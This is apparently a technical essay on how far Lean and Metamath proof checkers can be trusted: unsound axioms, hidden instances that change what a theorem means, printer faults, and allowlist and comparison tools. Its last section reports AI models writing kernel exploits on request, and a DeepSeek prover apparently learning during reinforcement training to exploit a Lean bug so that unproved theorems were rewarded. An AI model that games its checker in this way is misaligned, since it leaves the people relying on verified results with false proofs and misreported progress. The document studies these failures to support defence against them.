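An axiom is in effect an instruction to accept a statement. According to *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean reference manual, the statement only has to be well formed. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest of the logic.

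Here is a three-line example:

```
axiom sub_then_add (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
theorem one_eq_zero : 1 = 0 := sub_then_add 0 1
theorem anything : False := absurd one_eq_zero (by decide)
```

The axiom in the first line is that subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing. This is false for natural numbers in Lean, though it looks obvious, because 0 − 1 is 0 and adding 1 gives 1. The second line applies the axiom to 0 and 1, which yields 1 = 0. The third combines this with the fact that 1 is not 0 to derive False.

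Every correct checker that permits the axiom accepts the last two lines, because both theorems follow from the first line. The axiom is therefore a cause of common-mode failure that running more checkers cannot remove, however different their code is.

Trying a few numbers reveals what is wrong with `sub_then_add`. The problem is harder to spot in an example from Lean's manual, an axiom about functions that work on lists of any type, such as reversing a list. Under the axiom, applying such a function before or after changing every element gives the same result. This is true in some programming languages, where such a function cannot determine the type of the elements.

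The axiom is false in Lean, where the standard axioms allow a function to depend on whether its elements are natural numbers. For example, a function can empty any list of natural numbers and leave every other list unchanged. Given a list with one element that is not a number, replacing the element with 42 and then applying the function gives the empty list. Applying the function first leaves the list unchanged, so replacing the element afterward gives a list containing 42. The axiom says that these two results are equal. A careful reader could easily approve it, particularly one who knew that it held in another language.

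### Lean's seven standard axioms

The manual for version 4.34.0-rc1 lists seven:

| Axiom | What it asserts | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | Two propositions are equal if each implies the other | Mathematics |
| `Classical.choice` | A type known to have an element supplies one | Mathematics |
| `Quot.sound` | Related elements become equal when the user groups them into a quotient | Mathematics |
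| `sorryAx` | Anything | Marks a missing proof |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | True | Marks dependence on the compiler |
| `Lean.ofReduceBool` | If compiled code evaluates a truth value a to b, then a = b | Uses compiled results |
| `Lean.ofReduceNat` | The same for natural numbers | Uses compiled results |

Most mathematics in Lean depends on some of the first three, which are the ones Carneiro's consistency proof covers. The last three are deprecated because `native_decide` now creates its own axioms. A list of standard axioms therefore no longer includes every axiom that Lean itself may add to a proof.

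`sorryAx` is the most common reason an apparently finished theorem is unproved. When a user writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean fills the gap with this axiom and shows a warning, but only at that theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference, theorems that depend on it still get blue double check marks in the editor, which mean that the kernel has accepted their proofs. A project's final theorem can therefore look proved while a lemma in another file is still missing its proof.

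### How an axiom report works

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. If a theorem uses a lemma that relies on a library result containing `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. For the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the command listed the three mathematical axioms and the one that `native_decide` had created. This exposed the trick, which a second kernel would not have done by itself.

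A library update can introduce an axiom after someone has checked a project's axiom report. Suppose the library's maintainers replace a slow proof with `native_decide`. The theorem keeps its name and statement, so everything that uses it still compiles, but those results now depend on the compiler being correct. Lean's manual recommends using the `#guard_msgs` command to record the expected axiom report in the source file, so that the build fails if an update changes the report.

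Lean's axiom report shows only the dependencies that Lean records. In October 2023 Carneiro used compiled evaluation to prove False, and the report listed no axioms for his proof. Lean's kernel had used compiled code without recording this anywhere the report checks. The compiled function returned a random answer and the kernel evaluated it twice, so the proof succeeded about one time in four.

Morrison, one of Lean's developers, responded by creating the axiom `trustCompiler`, so that any use of compiled code would show up. Its first draft asserted False instead of True. Carneiro soon remarked that "the robots have discovered that this axiom is very effective", presumably because automatic proof search had started using it. Morrison then corrected the statement.

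lean4checker, the tool that replays compiled files, had rejected Carneiro's proof, though apparently only because it could not run the compiled function. Carneiro did not count this as a success. In his view the tool should have accepted the proof and shown that it depended on an extra axiom. He also pointed out that lean4checker did not tell users which axioms a proof used, so a proof based on a false axiom could pass.

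Rute argued in 2025 that a proof-checking tool should not rely on `#print axioms`, because it is user-interface code that may have bugs. Another participant in the same discussion noted that untrusted code can change what the command does. Manipulating the environment can also make the report wrong by hiding where a false theorem came from. It is safer to check an untrusted proof's axioms in the exported file, outside the process that built it.

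### What an allowlist does with the fake proof

nanoda does this with an allowlist, a list of axioms that it may accept. The documentation in *nanoda lib* describes two ways to treat an axiom that is not on the list. In the strict setting, which is the default, nanoda stops as soon as it finds one, even if no theorem uses it. In the other setting it leaves the axiom out, and fails only if a later declaration refers to it.

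The second, more lenient setting is usually the practical one. Lean's basic library declares `sorryAx` for metaprograms to use, so an export may contain the axiom even when every proof is complete. The strict setting would reject such a file, while the lenient one accepts it but still rejects a theorem that depends on `sorry`.

Trail of Bits does not report running an external checker on its proof, but the documentation of each tool makes the results fairly predictable:

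| Tool and policy | Expected verdict on the fake proof |
|---|---|
| Lean's editor, without an axiom report | Accepts |
| lean4checker, if nobody inspects the axioms | Accepts |
| nanoda, three mathematical axioms, strict | Rejects the file when it finds an unlisted axiom |
| nanoda, three mathematical axioms, lenient | Rejects the theorem because it uses an unlisted axiom |
| nanoda, with the new axiom on the list | Accepts |
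| comparator, three mathematical axioms | Rejects |

SafeVerify should reject the proof as well, since according to Reservoir it allows only the three mathematical axioms.

A permitted axiom can mean more in one program than in another. Hanson (2026) noticed in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* that Mathlib's daily nanoda run permitted a fourth axiom. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, explained that two definitions in Lean's basic library refer to `trustCompiler`, so nanoda cannot process them without it. Robin Arnez added that this was harmless because nanoda cannot run compiled code. Nanoda treats the axiom only as a proof of `True`.

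Accepting `trustCompiler` requires much more trust in an ordinary Lean session than in nanoda, because the official kernel can run compiled code. Arnez showed that Lean could derive the substance of `ofReduceBool` from `trustCompiler` alone. A user who copied Mathlib's list of permitted axioms from nanoda into a tool with access to the compiler would be trusting far more than Mathlib does.

### Definitions as axioms in Metamath

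In Lean, a definition names an expression that the kernel has checked. It cannot introduce a contradiction, because anyone could replace the name with the expression. The verifiers for Metamath, an older and much simpler proof system, do not check definitions this way. People have written many verifiers for Metamath, so it is a natural example of the protection that several checkers offer.

A Metamath database marks each statement as either assumed, with `$a`, or proved, with `$p`. Axioms and definitions are both assumed. Wheeler (2019) told the Metamath mailing list, in *Improved definition checking of set.mm, and df-sbc no longer an exception*, that verifiers "merely confirm" that the proved statements follow from the assumed ones. A contributor to the thread *Minimalist Metamath* summed up this policy as "garbage in, garbage out". For example, if somebody defined a new symbol c as 0 and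 then defined it again as 1, every correct verifier would accept a proof that 0 = 1.

Another user, Goto, asked the list about this in *Uncomfortable with definitions as axioms ... help?* (2022). Carneiro, who also works on Metamath, answered that the concern was justified. He had observed that definitions in set.mm, Metamath's main database, follow a regular pattern, and that any definition with that pattern is a conservative extension, meaning that the only new statements it makes provable are ones that contain the new symbol. He therefore added a definition checker to mmj2, a separate tool for writing Metamath proofs.

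mmj2 is thus the tool that checks whether definitions are sound, and an ordinary verifier misses any error that it finds there. In 2019, after a contributor posted an unsound definition that caused problems, Carneiro improved mmj2's check so that it rejected the example. Wheeler reported that the new version had become part of the automatic tests for changes to set.mm.

According to the thread *RFC*, the check excludes four basic definitions, including those of "if and only if" and of equality between classes, and new software may have to treat these as additional axioms. Definitions can also contain extra variables, and the choice of those variables must not affect the definition's meaning. Benoit, a contributor to the mailing list, explained that mmj2 sometimes tries to prove this itself, so whether a definition passes may depend on how good mmj2's algorithm is.

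A second definition checker proved useful. Its author reports in *New $j commands; LTL section is not valid* that it was stricter than mmj2 about the order in which symbols appear, and that the project uncovered a number of subtle errors in set.mm. For instance, some symbols had no definition because somebody had disabled the definition but left the symbol in place. Another ordinary verifier would have found none of these errors, because ordinary verifiers don't check definitions.

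The question is not entirely settled. Giotto (2025) claims in *A flaw in the metamath definition system?* that Metamath and similar systems have a soundness problem even with sound definitions.

This case also qualifies Paulson's argument for small kernels. Metamath's verifiers are small partly because they accept definitions without the step-by-step check that Isabelle/HOL's kernel makes. The definitions still have to be checked, and if a single tool outside the verifiers does this, adding verifiers doesn't make that check more reliable.

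### What a short list catches and what it lets through

In Lean, checking each proof against a list of three allowed axioms exposes failures like the fake proof. The check takes almost no effort and catches missing proofs, compiled computations and homemade axioms in one step. Mathlib follows this policy, according to Morrison. However, *Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang, 2025) noted in May 2025 that Mathlib's automatic tests did not yet enforce a ban on the tactic, and proposed a check for it.

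The list catches unlisted axioms but not false ones that the user has permitted, and some users have good reasons for longer lists. Rute mentions CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems that uses axioms in some of its problem statements. An evaluator has to permit these axioms, and if one is false, a submission can use it to prove anything. nanoda's list contains the names of axioms, so a user who adds one should also read what it asserts.

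An axiom's safety also depends on the rest of the system. Propositional extensionality is harmless in Lean as far as anyone knows, but it contradicted Coq's guard condition in 2013.

Compiled evaluation gives projects a reason to keep long lists of allowed axioms. Böving gives the example of checking a SAT solver's certificate of hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes, which Lean's kernel would have trouble processing. The Lean Language Reference considers native evaluation generally trustworthy inside an established tactic such as `bv_decide`, which uses it for problems about fixed-width binary numbers. But each computation adds a new axiom, so a project with 500 computations needs 500 extra entries in its list. A tool that instead allowed every axiom with `native` in its name would also have allowed the one in the fake proof.

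In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) described trusting the old single axiom as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", because any library can replace a function's compiled version. He found the axiom useful only for checking that a proof did not depend on it. The new design at least lets a reader examine each claim separately.

GasStationManager proposed going further by accepting a `native_decide` step only if someone also proves the same statement without it. He set up a Claude-based AI agent to look for such proofs, and it eventually succeeded on all the examples he had tried, which came from solutions by two AI provers, Aristotle and Kimina Prover. If Lean's logic is consistent, the agent should never be able to prove the axiom in the fake proof, because ordinary evaluation proves the opposite.

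This works for the small calculations that AI provers tend to give the compiler. It does not solve Böving's problem, because a replacement proof for a gigabyte certificate would be as hard for the kernel to process as the certificate. He also ruled out verifying the present compiler, since the developers would have to repair the correctness proof whenever they changed the compiler. He suggested building separate evaluation engines that people could trust. Until those exist, anyone who needs such a result has to permit the axiom, and every kernel that reads the proof will accept the compiler's result without checking it.

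## Theorem statements that say something other than they appear to say

A theorem can mislead its readers even if its proof uses no axioms and every kernel is correct. In May 2025, when Rute was asking for an official tool to check untrusted proofs, he gave a two-line example:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

In Lean, the symbol + has no fixed meaning. When the elaborator finds it between two natural numbers, it looks for an instance, a declaration that supplies addition for that type. It normally finds the one in Lean's basic library, but Rute's first line declares another, defined as multiplication, and Lean uses the newer one. Lean still displays the theorem on the second line as 1 + 0 = 0, but it now means 1 × 0 = 0, which `rfl` proves by computation.

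### Why every tool passes the example

According to Rute, the file builds, lean4checker accepts it, and neither the axiom report nor the commands that display a theorem give any warning. He added that this is not a soundness bug.

Each tool works correctly, but none is designed to check whether the theorem means what a reader expects. The build succeeds because the code compiles and no proof is missing. lean4checker finds a valid proof of a true theorem. The axiom report lists nothing suspicious because the new addition is a definition, not an axiom. The display commands show the text the author typed.

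Adding more kernels would not help either, because each would receive a statement about multiplication and correctly accept its proof.

### Three different faults

A theorem statement can mislead in at least three ways. The printed text may differ from the statement the kernel checked. The checked statement may depend on a definition that somebody has changed. Or the statement may not express the theorem its author intended, even though Lean displays it faithfully and all its definitions are the usual ones.

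Rute's example depends on a changed definition, but Lean's display makes the change much harder to notice. Anyone who types `1 + 0 = 0` further down in the same file gets the same internal statement as the theorem, so the printed text is accurate there. The word `local` confines the new definition of addition to that file. In another file that imports the theorem, Lean still prints `1 + 0 = 0`, but a user who types that text gets the ordinary, false statement instead of the one that was proved.

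#### Hidden instances

Lean normally hides instances because displaying them would make most formulas unreadable. Lean's documentation describes how this can produce confusing error messages. Two hash-table types with different hidden instances both print as `HashMap Nat Nat`, so Lean could report that an argument has type `HashMap Nat Nat` when it should have type `HashMap Nat Nat`. To avoid this, a built-in function compares the two types and turns on a fuller display, `pp.explicit`, where they differ.

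That function does not run for Rute's theorem, because there is only one statement and so no mismatch to report. A suspicious reader could turn on the fuller display by hand and would find `instNatAdd` in the formula, whereas Lean's own instance is called `instAddNat`. In a formula with dozens of such names, few people would spot the difference.

#### Changed definitions

A changed definition at least leaves evidence. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) discusses a system in which people write requirements in English and a proof assistant translates them into logic, using a vocabulary that users can extend. A dishonest user could define "monotone" so that every function counts as monotone. The checker would correctly accept a proof that some function is monotone, but the false definition would remain in the record for an auditor to find. With a kernel bug, the statement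 and its definitions may all be correct, so an auditor who read only those would find nothing wrong.

#### Faithful display of the wrong theorem

The third fault needs neither a trick nor a hidden name. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Two attempts to state it in Lean might look like this:

```
∀ n : Nat, ∃ p : Nat, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
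∀ n : Nat, ∃ p : Nat, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, states that for every n there is a number p that is larger than n and begins a pair of twin primes. If a formal version replaces that "and" with an implication arrow, p has to begin such a pair only if it is larger than n. The altered statement has a one-line proof, because 0 is never larger than n and so choosing p = 0 satisfies it for every n.

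People who know Lean well make mistakes of this kind too, as Morrison did in the first draft of the axiom `trustCompiler`.

Requirements for programs are especially easy to get wrong. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss imagined a teacher who asks for a function that takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n. A lazy student proves by contradiction that such a function exists, then uses Lean's keyword `partial` to define one as an endless loop. Lean allows this because the student has shown that the type has an element. The function has the type the teacher asked for but never returns anything, and the teacher forgot to require that it finish. Rute pointed out that the student doesn't even need `partial`, since Lean's library has a function that searches for the smallest number with a given property. That version finds an answer by trying every number in turn, although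 the teacher may have wanted a more ingenious method.

### Pollack's question about the printer

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Robert Pollack (1997) asks what someone should do on receiving computer files that supposedly prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The reader has to determine whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic, and whether the theorem they derive is really Fermat's. A machine can check the derivation, but only a person who understands both the formal statement and the informal idea can judge whether they match.

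Pollack recommends rechecking the derivation with simple, independent programs, much as Lean's developers now recommend. For the theorem, he argues that people need to read only the statement, the assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. They can skip the rest of the proof, however long and ugly, because the checker has dealt with it.

But the reader needs a program to display even those parts. The screen shows a string of characters, while the checker works on a tree of symbols in memory. Pollack argues that the checker's verdict is worthless unless the reader understands how the two correspond, however reliably the checker handles trees. He complains that people often forget this when discussing systems with a small kernel, such as Isabelle, and treat the kernel as the only critical part. The reader must also trust the program that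 lists the assumptions, because the proof is too long to search by hand.

Pollack therefore wants every proof checker to support an official syntax that programs can parse and print by simple, published rules. Users could still work in a richer notation and fall back on the official one when needed. Lean's export format has simple rules, but it was designed for programs, and few people would choose to read theorems in it.

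He is less worried about whether a person can understand the statement once it is on the page. He thinks this is no harder than understanding a statement in an ordinary paper, because the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks much like the informal one. That is fair for a theorem about whole numbers, addition and powers, but less convincing in modern algebraic geometry, where a one-line statement may depend on hundreds of definitions.

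Pollack relies on shared libraries for those definitions. Many mathematicians using the same definition of a prime number should eventually notice if it is wrong. This is a good argument for using Mathlib's definitions instead of writing new ones. But shared definitions don't protect against Rute's example, because Lean's definition of addition is correct and the theorem doesn't use it.

### Wiedijk's test for printers

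In a 2012 paper called "Pollack-inconsistency", Freek Wiedijk turned Pollack's demand into a property that people can test. Ken Kubota, who develops a proof system called R0, describes the property as a system's ability to parse correctly the formulas that it has printed itself. For every internal formula t, a Pollack-consistent system satisfies

parse(print(t)) = t.

A system is Pollack-inconsistent if, for some formula, parsing the printed form does not return the same formula. This must happen whenever two different formulas have the same printed form, because the parser can turn that text back into only one of them. Rute's theorem and the ordinary 1 + 0 = 0 are such a pair.

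According to Kubota, Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and several other systems. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formal verification, reports that the proof assistants of the time were Pollack-inconsistent to some extent, and that their developers could fix this by changing the printing and parsing code without changing the kernels.

*Stateless HOL* (Wiedijk, 2011) gives an example from a version of HOL Light that lets users undo definitions. A user defines X as 0, proves that X = 0, undoes the definition and then defines X as 1. The old theorem is still valid because the kernel identifies each constant by its name and definition, so it treats the two Xs as different. But the printer shows only the name, so the old theorem still appears as X = 0, even though a user who types that formula now is stating that 1 = 0, which is false.

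Wiedijk suggests a simple repair. Before printing a constant, the printer checks that its name still refers to that constant. If it doesn't, the system prints something like "obsolete theorem" in place of the formula. This check alone would not catch Rute's example, where the name + still refers to the same general operation and only the hidden instance has changed. A printer for Lean would also have to compare the instances.

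#### A current fault in Isabelle

Printers still have such faults. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that Isabelle2025-2 wrongly drops a type annotation when it prints certain pairs of constants. Users also have trouble making Isabelle print the types of constants and bound variables at all, so an empty list of natural numbers, for instance, appears as just an empty list.

A theorem can appear to say something different if the printer leaves out a type. For example, the statement that x = y for all x and y is true for a type with only one element and false for the natural numbers. Printed without its type, the trivial true version looks like a theorem that all things are equal.

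Printing every type would make most formulas unreadable, so the printer has to find a small set of type annotations from which the parser can recover the rest. The 2026 paper defines this problem precisely and includes formal proofs that AI agents helped write. One of the human experts noticed that a core part of the algorithm reduces to a standard problem with known solutions. Isabelle's existing method came from a tool that reconstructs readable proofs, and several other tools have since reused the method's code. A fault in that code could therefore affect what users of all those tools see, much as an imported data type once gave two Lean checkers the same bug.

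#### What the round trip misses

Even a Pollack-consistent system can mislead its users. If a printer showed "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", and the parser swapped them back, every formula would survive being printed and parsed again, but readers would misunderstand it. Mark Adams, who wrote about how his checker HOL Zero deals with Pollack-inconsistency, therefore also requires faithfulness, meaning that the printed text must represent the internal formula correctly. Kubota thinks a system should have both properties but doubts that highly interactive proof assistants can achieve them against a malicious user.

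Lean is a hard case because its users can change so much of its notation. An external checker's printer can ignore the notation in the submitted file, but its output is then hard to read. *Future work and open issues*, a chapter of the guide for people who write checkers, points out that adding features to make the output more readable enlarges the trusted base. It also considers replacing the printer with a trusted parser, as in Carneiro's Metamath Zero. The reader would then rely on the source text, and the parser would guarantee its meaning. But a Lean file can introduce new syntax as it goes along, so the parser's behavior depends on the file that the reader is trying to check.

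### Comparing the submission with a trusted statement

Readers can avoid most of these problems by using comparator or SafeVerify to compare the submission with a statement they trust.

In Rute's example, the trusted file would contain `theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0` with the proof left open and addition unchanged. Its internal statement refers to `instAddNat`, while the submission's refers to `instNatAdd`. Lean displays the two statements identically, but Comparator compares their internal forms and rejects the submission. To pass, the submitter would have to prove that one plus zero is zero in ordinary arithmetic, which is impossible if Lean is consistent.

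| Fault | Would more kernels expose it? | Would typing the printed text into a clean file expose it? | Would comparison with a correct trusted statement expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The printed text differs from the internal statement | No | Usually | Yes |
| The statement uses a changed definition | No | Yes, if the clean file has the original definition | Yes |
| The statement does not express the intended theorem | No | No | Yes |

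The last column assumes that the trusted statement is right, which is a large assumption for the third fault.

#### How exact the comparison should be

In the 2025 discussion, Rute worried that an honest submission might fail because Lean had found an instance by a different route and so produced a statement that was definitionally equal to the trusted one but not identical. A program that also accepted definitionally equal statements would depend on the kernel's comparison procedure, which in the official kernel had the order-dependent cache until August 2026. A strict comparison may waste an honest person's time, but it is much simpler to implement correctly.

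Carneiro preferred a different arrangement, in which the trusted file defines a proposition, such as `RiemannHypothesis`, and the kernel confirms that the submitted proof has that proposition as its type. He disliked stating the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, because a submission might cite the unfinished theorem. Comparator does use an unfinished theorem, but its axiom check should reject such a submission, since a proof that cites the theorem would depend on `sorryAx`.

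Rute replied that people who grade students or train AI models seldom write theorems as a single named proposition. Carneiro conceded that his approach handled universe levels badly. He also noticed that SafeVerify trusted the files a submission imported, so a dishonest submitter could have put almost anything in them. SafeVerify's author had been using it for single-file submissions, where the problem did not arise, and agreed that files written by the submitter would need checking too.

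Comparing statements is harder when the submitter also has to supply a definition, as in many programming exercises. The trusted file then contains a requirement about a function that does not exist yet, and its meaning depends on the function the submitter writes. SafeVerify's author saw nothing wrong with this, since it is the purpose of the exercise, but the requirement then has to exclude every useless function, including Voss's endless loop.

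### When the trusted statement is wrong

The Lean Language Reference says that comparator's check is meaningful if the theorem statement in the trusted file is correct. Suppose the trusted file's author had included Rute's changed addition, perhaps by copying the opening lines of someone else's file. Both files would then contain a statement about multiplication. Comparator would find that the statements matched, both kernels would accept the proof, and the axiom check would pass. The same would happen with the faulty version of the twin prime conjecture.

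A mistake in an official statement can affect everyone who uses it. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) reports 28 new results about equations in algebra and counts a result only after an official Lean environment has accepted its proof. The paper claims correctness only relative to the official encoding of the problem. If that encoding had a mistake, all 28 results could be wrong in the same way, and a second kernel would still accept every proof. However, there is only one encoding to inspect, and everyone who uses it has a reason to inspect it.

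Authors can make the inspection easier by keeping the trusted part short. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper with a long computer-assisted proof, lists everything a reader has to trust. The list includes the formal statement of the main theorem, which depends on four short definitions in a single file. A mathematician who knows the subject could probably check those in an afternoon without reading any of the proof.

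The same list includes the formal statements of two results from other papers that the proof takes as axioms. A mistake there could do more damage than a mistake in the main theorem. A misstated main theorem is still true once proved, even if it isn't what the authors intended, but a misstated axiom may be false, in which case the proof establishes nothing.

Rute recommends that someone other than the prover write the trusted statement, test it extensively and, ideally, inspect its internal form. One useful test is to look for a very short proof, which would have immediately exposed the faulty twin prime statement. Another is to try small cases. If a statement involves subtraction, trying 3 − 5 will show whether the author remembered that it equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

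It also helps to have two people write the statement separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. Pollack recommends something similar for definitions. He sees no need for one official definition of a concept, as long as people prove how the different versions are related. With the two twin prime statements, the attempt would fail because the faulty version is trivially true, so proving it equivalent to the correct one would amount to proving the twin prime conjecture itself.

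A second person who formalizes the same theorem can catch a misstatement that a second kernel cannot, but both people may make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately from one specification and still forgot the same geometric case. Two people who formalize a theorem will often start from the same paper. If the paper leaves out a condition that every specialist takes for granted, both may leave it out, and Lean will confirm that their statements are equivalent.

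## AI systems searching for proofs that every checker wrongly accepts

Mistakes in checkers and theorem statements become more dangerous when a program writes thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes, as AI systems now routinely do. Sometimes a person asks the system to look for soundness bugs, which is ordinary security testing. It is more worrying when a person asks only for a proof of a theorem and gets back something that passes the check without proving the theorem, because nobody involved is looking for a bug.

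### Searches for bugs on request

In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, look for proofs of False in several proof checkers. The search took about 72 hours, and experts gave the model hints.

| Checker | Proofs of False found |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

Stérin attached caveats to this apparent ranking, chiefly that the hints for Rocq were more precise. A hint about where to look can save most of the work of finding a bug, so the seven for Rocq partly reflect the quality of the hints.

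The zero for the official kernel is not very reassuring either, because in March the kernel already contained the bug behind Kumar's false Collatz disproof, and the search missed it.

The results are mildly encouraging for people who run several checkers. The search found no invalid proof that the official kernel accepted, so that kernel would presumably have rejected the three that nanoda or lean4lean wrongly accepted. But the counts treat each checker separately, so we can't use them to judge how hard it would have been to find one invalid proof that passed them all.

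In July, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in the official kernel that let him make it accept False, which Stérin's search had not managed four months earlier. According to Lean FRO, the bug gave attackers no new options.

Selsam's three reports in August also came from work with OpenAI's internal AI models. Lean FRO describes this work as adversarial testing and notes that all three routes to False need a deliberately constructed input. These routes posed little risk to a project that only compiles its own ordinary code.

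The models pointed out suspicious code and also wrote working exploits, including the two for the faulty cache and, according to The Lean Language Reference, the second one for the faulty proposition test. Writing an exploit is a separate skill from noticing a fault. Kernels contain many oddities that do no harm until somebody finds a way to derive False from one of them.

The public record doesn't include which models Selsam used, how long they ran or how many attempts failed, so we can't compare his success rate with Stérin's. It does show that requiring a proof to pass both the official kernel and nanoda would have blocked two of the three routes, leaving only the proposition test.

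De Moura expects more of this. In a comment after the July bug, quoted by the computer-security site Openwall (2026), he wrote, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

### A prover that left its theorems unproved

The best-documented case of a model cheating a proof check without being asked to is older and involves no kernel bug. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) presents two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that write Lean proofs, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 671 billion. DeepSeek trained them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded kinds more likely. A proof received a reward of 1 if the checking program verified it and 0 otherwise, so anything the program wrongly accepted as a proof would also receive 1.

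The paper reported that the small model had unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the large one had not, all from PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate mathematics competition problems. The small model's proofs often used Lean's functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. The paper presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

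Lean users became suspicious after about a day. In the discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, started by Jiang (2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?`. This tactic searches the library for a lemma that might help, and if it cannot finish the proof, it leaves a gap, just as `sorry` does.

Normally Lean warns about the gap. In the old version that DeepSeek used, a failed `apply?` could suppress the warning and any later errors, and Lean would then silently leave the theorem out of its environment. This happened only under certain conditions, which the cardinal-number functions helped create. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that the previous prover's check relied on Lean's messages and that the new prover should use the same method. If so, a proof that produced no warnings or errors counted as correct.

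Thomas Zhu, who did much of the investigation, first thought the cardinal numbers were a coincidence. He later decided that the model had probably found the fault and was using it. He kept the paper's word "skill", but described it as "the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment".

#### What the re-checks caught

No kernel received the theorem, so the tools that caught the trick were those that checked whether the expected theorem was present. Rob Lewis's autograder for students' Lean homework reported that the declaration was missing. GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to the old version of Lean and ran it on the 439 proofs that DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, another set of competition problems. SafeVerify accepted 438 and rejected one, also because the declaration was missing.

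The model probably learned the trick from its rewards. Xin had never seen `apply?` in proofs by the earlier model. But Rute asked why a model that could "solve" anything this way did it so rarely. Leni Aniva suggested that training had not gone on long enough for the trick to dominate. DeepSeek's training records would settle the matter, but they are not public.

DeepSeek later revised the paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but maintained that the large model's outputs did not show this behavior. GasStationManager was not convinced. DeepSeek had also removed the bad miniF2F proof from its published files and lowered the large model's score by one, which suggests that the large model had written it.

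The large model's PutnamBench results held up much better. In June 2025 George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, ran SafeVerify on its 49 proofs, and all of them passed. He then compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that two had slight mistakes that made them much easier. With the corrected statements, the model's total fell to 47 out of 657.

Every kernel would rightly have accepted those two proofs. Nobody claims that the model searched for faulty statements, and it didn't need to, because a search over hundreds of problems is most likely to solve the ones that somebody has accidentally made easy. According to Rute, the revised paper also gives an example from CombiBench in which the model exploited contradictory assumptions in a problem. Correct kernels would have accepted that proof too.

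### Why search changes the arithmetic

Knight and Leveson used random inputs, but an AI system searching for an invalid proof that passes all the checkers needs to find only one. A low rate of joint failure on random inputs is therefore much less reassuring against such a search.

Suppose that one candidate proof in a million is invalid but passes every checker in use. Call this probability q. The chance that n independent attempts include at least one such proof is

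1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

In each training round, DeepSeek had its model write 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, or 8,192 candidates in total. If q is one in a million, a mathematician who checks a few proofs a week can ignore the risk, but a single training round has a 0.8 percent chance of producing at least one joint false acceptance. That chance rises to 63 percent after 122 rounds, or about a million candidates, and to 98 percent after 500 rounds.

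This calculation is too kind to the checkers, because it assumes that the model learns nothing along the way. Consider an invented batch of 155 candidates and two checkers, A and B:

| Candidates | Number | Accepted by A | Accepted by both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Invalid, using a flaw that only A has | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Invalid, using a flaw that A and B share | 5 | 5 | 5 |
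| Total | 155 | 155 | 105 |

Checker A alone accepts 155 proofs, of which 55 (about 35 percent) are invalid. Requiring B to accept as well leaves 105 proofs, of which 5 (just under 5 percent) are invalid. B was well worth running because it removed 50 of the 55 invalid proofs.

If the developer trains the model on whatever both checkers accept, proofs that exploit A's private flaw get no reward, and the model should gradually stop writing them. The shared flaw is the only one that training still rewards the model for exploiting. Comparing the checkers' verdicts would not reveal the problem, since A and B agree on all 105 proofs, including the 5 bad ones.

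The proportion of accepted proofs that are invalid is likely to rise as the problems get harder. Valid proofs become scarce, but a proof of False can still be used to prove any theorem just as easily. If the next batch contains only 10 valid proofs and still has 5 that exploit the shared flaw, a third of the accepted proofs are invalid.

Some training methods make this worse. DeepSeek used one called GRPO, which compares each attempt with a group of attempts at the same problem. It usually subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 32 attempts succeed, each success gets a score of 1. If only one succeeds, its score is √31, or about 5.6. A lone success on a hard problem is therefore reinforced most strongly, which is sensible for a real breakthrough but harmful if the proof is an exploit.

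DeepSeek trained only on difficult problems that its model could already solve. This should help, because invalid proofs then have to compete with valid ones. It helps less if the same faulty check determines which problems the model can solve.

A developer could also keep a third checker, C, out of training and run it afterwards on a sample of the accepted proofs. If C lacks the shared flaw, it will reject the bad proofs and expose the flaw. Adding C to the reward would stop training from rewarding proofs that exploit that flaw, but C would then no longer be an independent test of the trained model. The choice of C also matters, since nanoda, used as a held-out check on the official kernel, would have accepted the August proof, whereas lean4lean would probably have rejected it.

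### How checkers and defenders slow a search down

Every added checker makes the search longer, unless it has exactly the same flaws as the others. In the example with a million candidates, suppose a new checker accepts one in ten of the invalid proofs that passed the old ones. The searcher then needs about 1,220 rounds instead of 122 for the same chance of success. If the new checker accepts only one in a thousand, the search takes 122,000 rounds. If it rejects all of them, the search cannot succeed.

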